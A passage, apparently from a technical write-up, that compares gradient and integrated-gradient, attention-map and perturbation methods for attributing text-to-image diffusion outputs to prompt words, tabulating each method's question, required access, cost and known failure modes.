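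Until such a comparison exists, the choice between the three families depends mainly on the question and on what access the user has:

| Family | Question | Access | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and IG | How sensitive is the output to each word, or how does its change from a baseline divide among the words? | Weights and derivatives | For one region: about 4 generations for a plain gradient, 200 for IG | Plain gradients vanish when the output saturates. IG depends on the baseline and cannot distinguish words that replace each other from words that need each other. |
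| Attention maps | Which tokens did each part of the image attend to? | Attention weights inside the denoiser | Almost nothing extra | They omit content and sign, and can highlight words whose removal changes nothing. |
| Perturbation | What changes without this word? | Prompt and seed; encoder outputs for padding swaps | One generation per word and seed | It misses words that can replace each other, and one edit can change the whole picture. |
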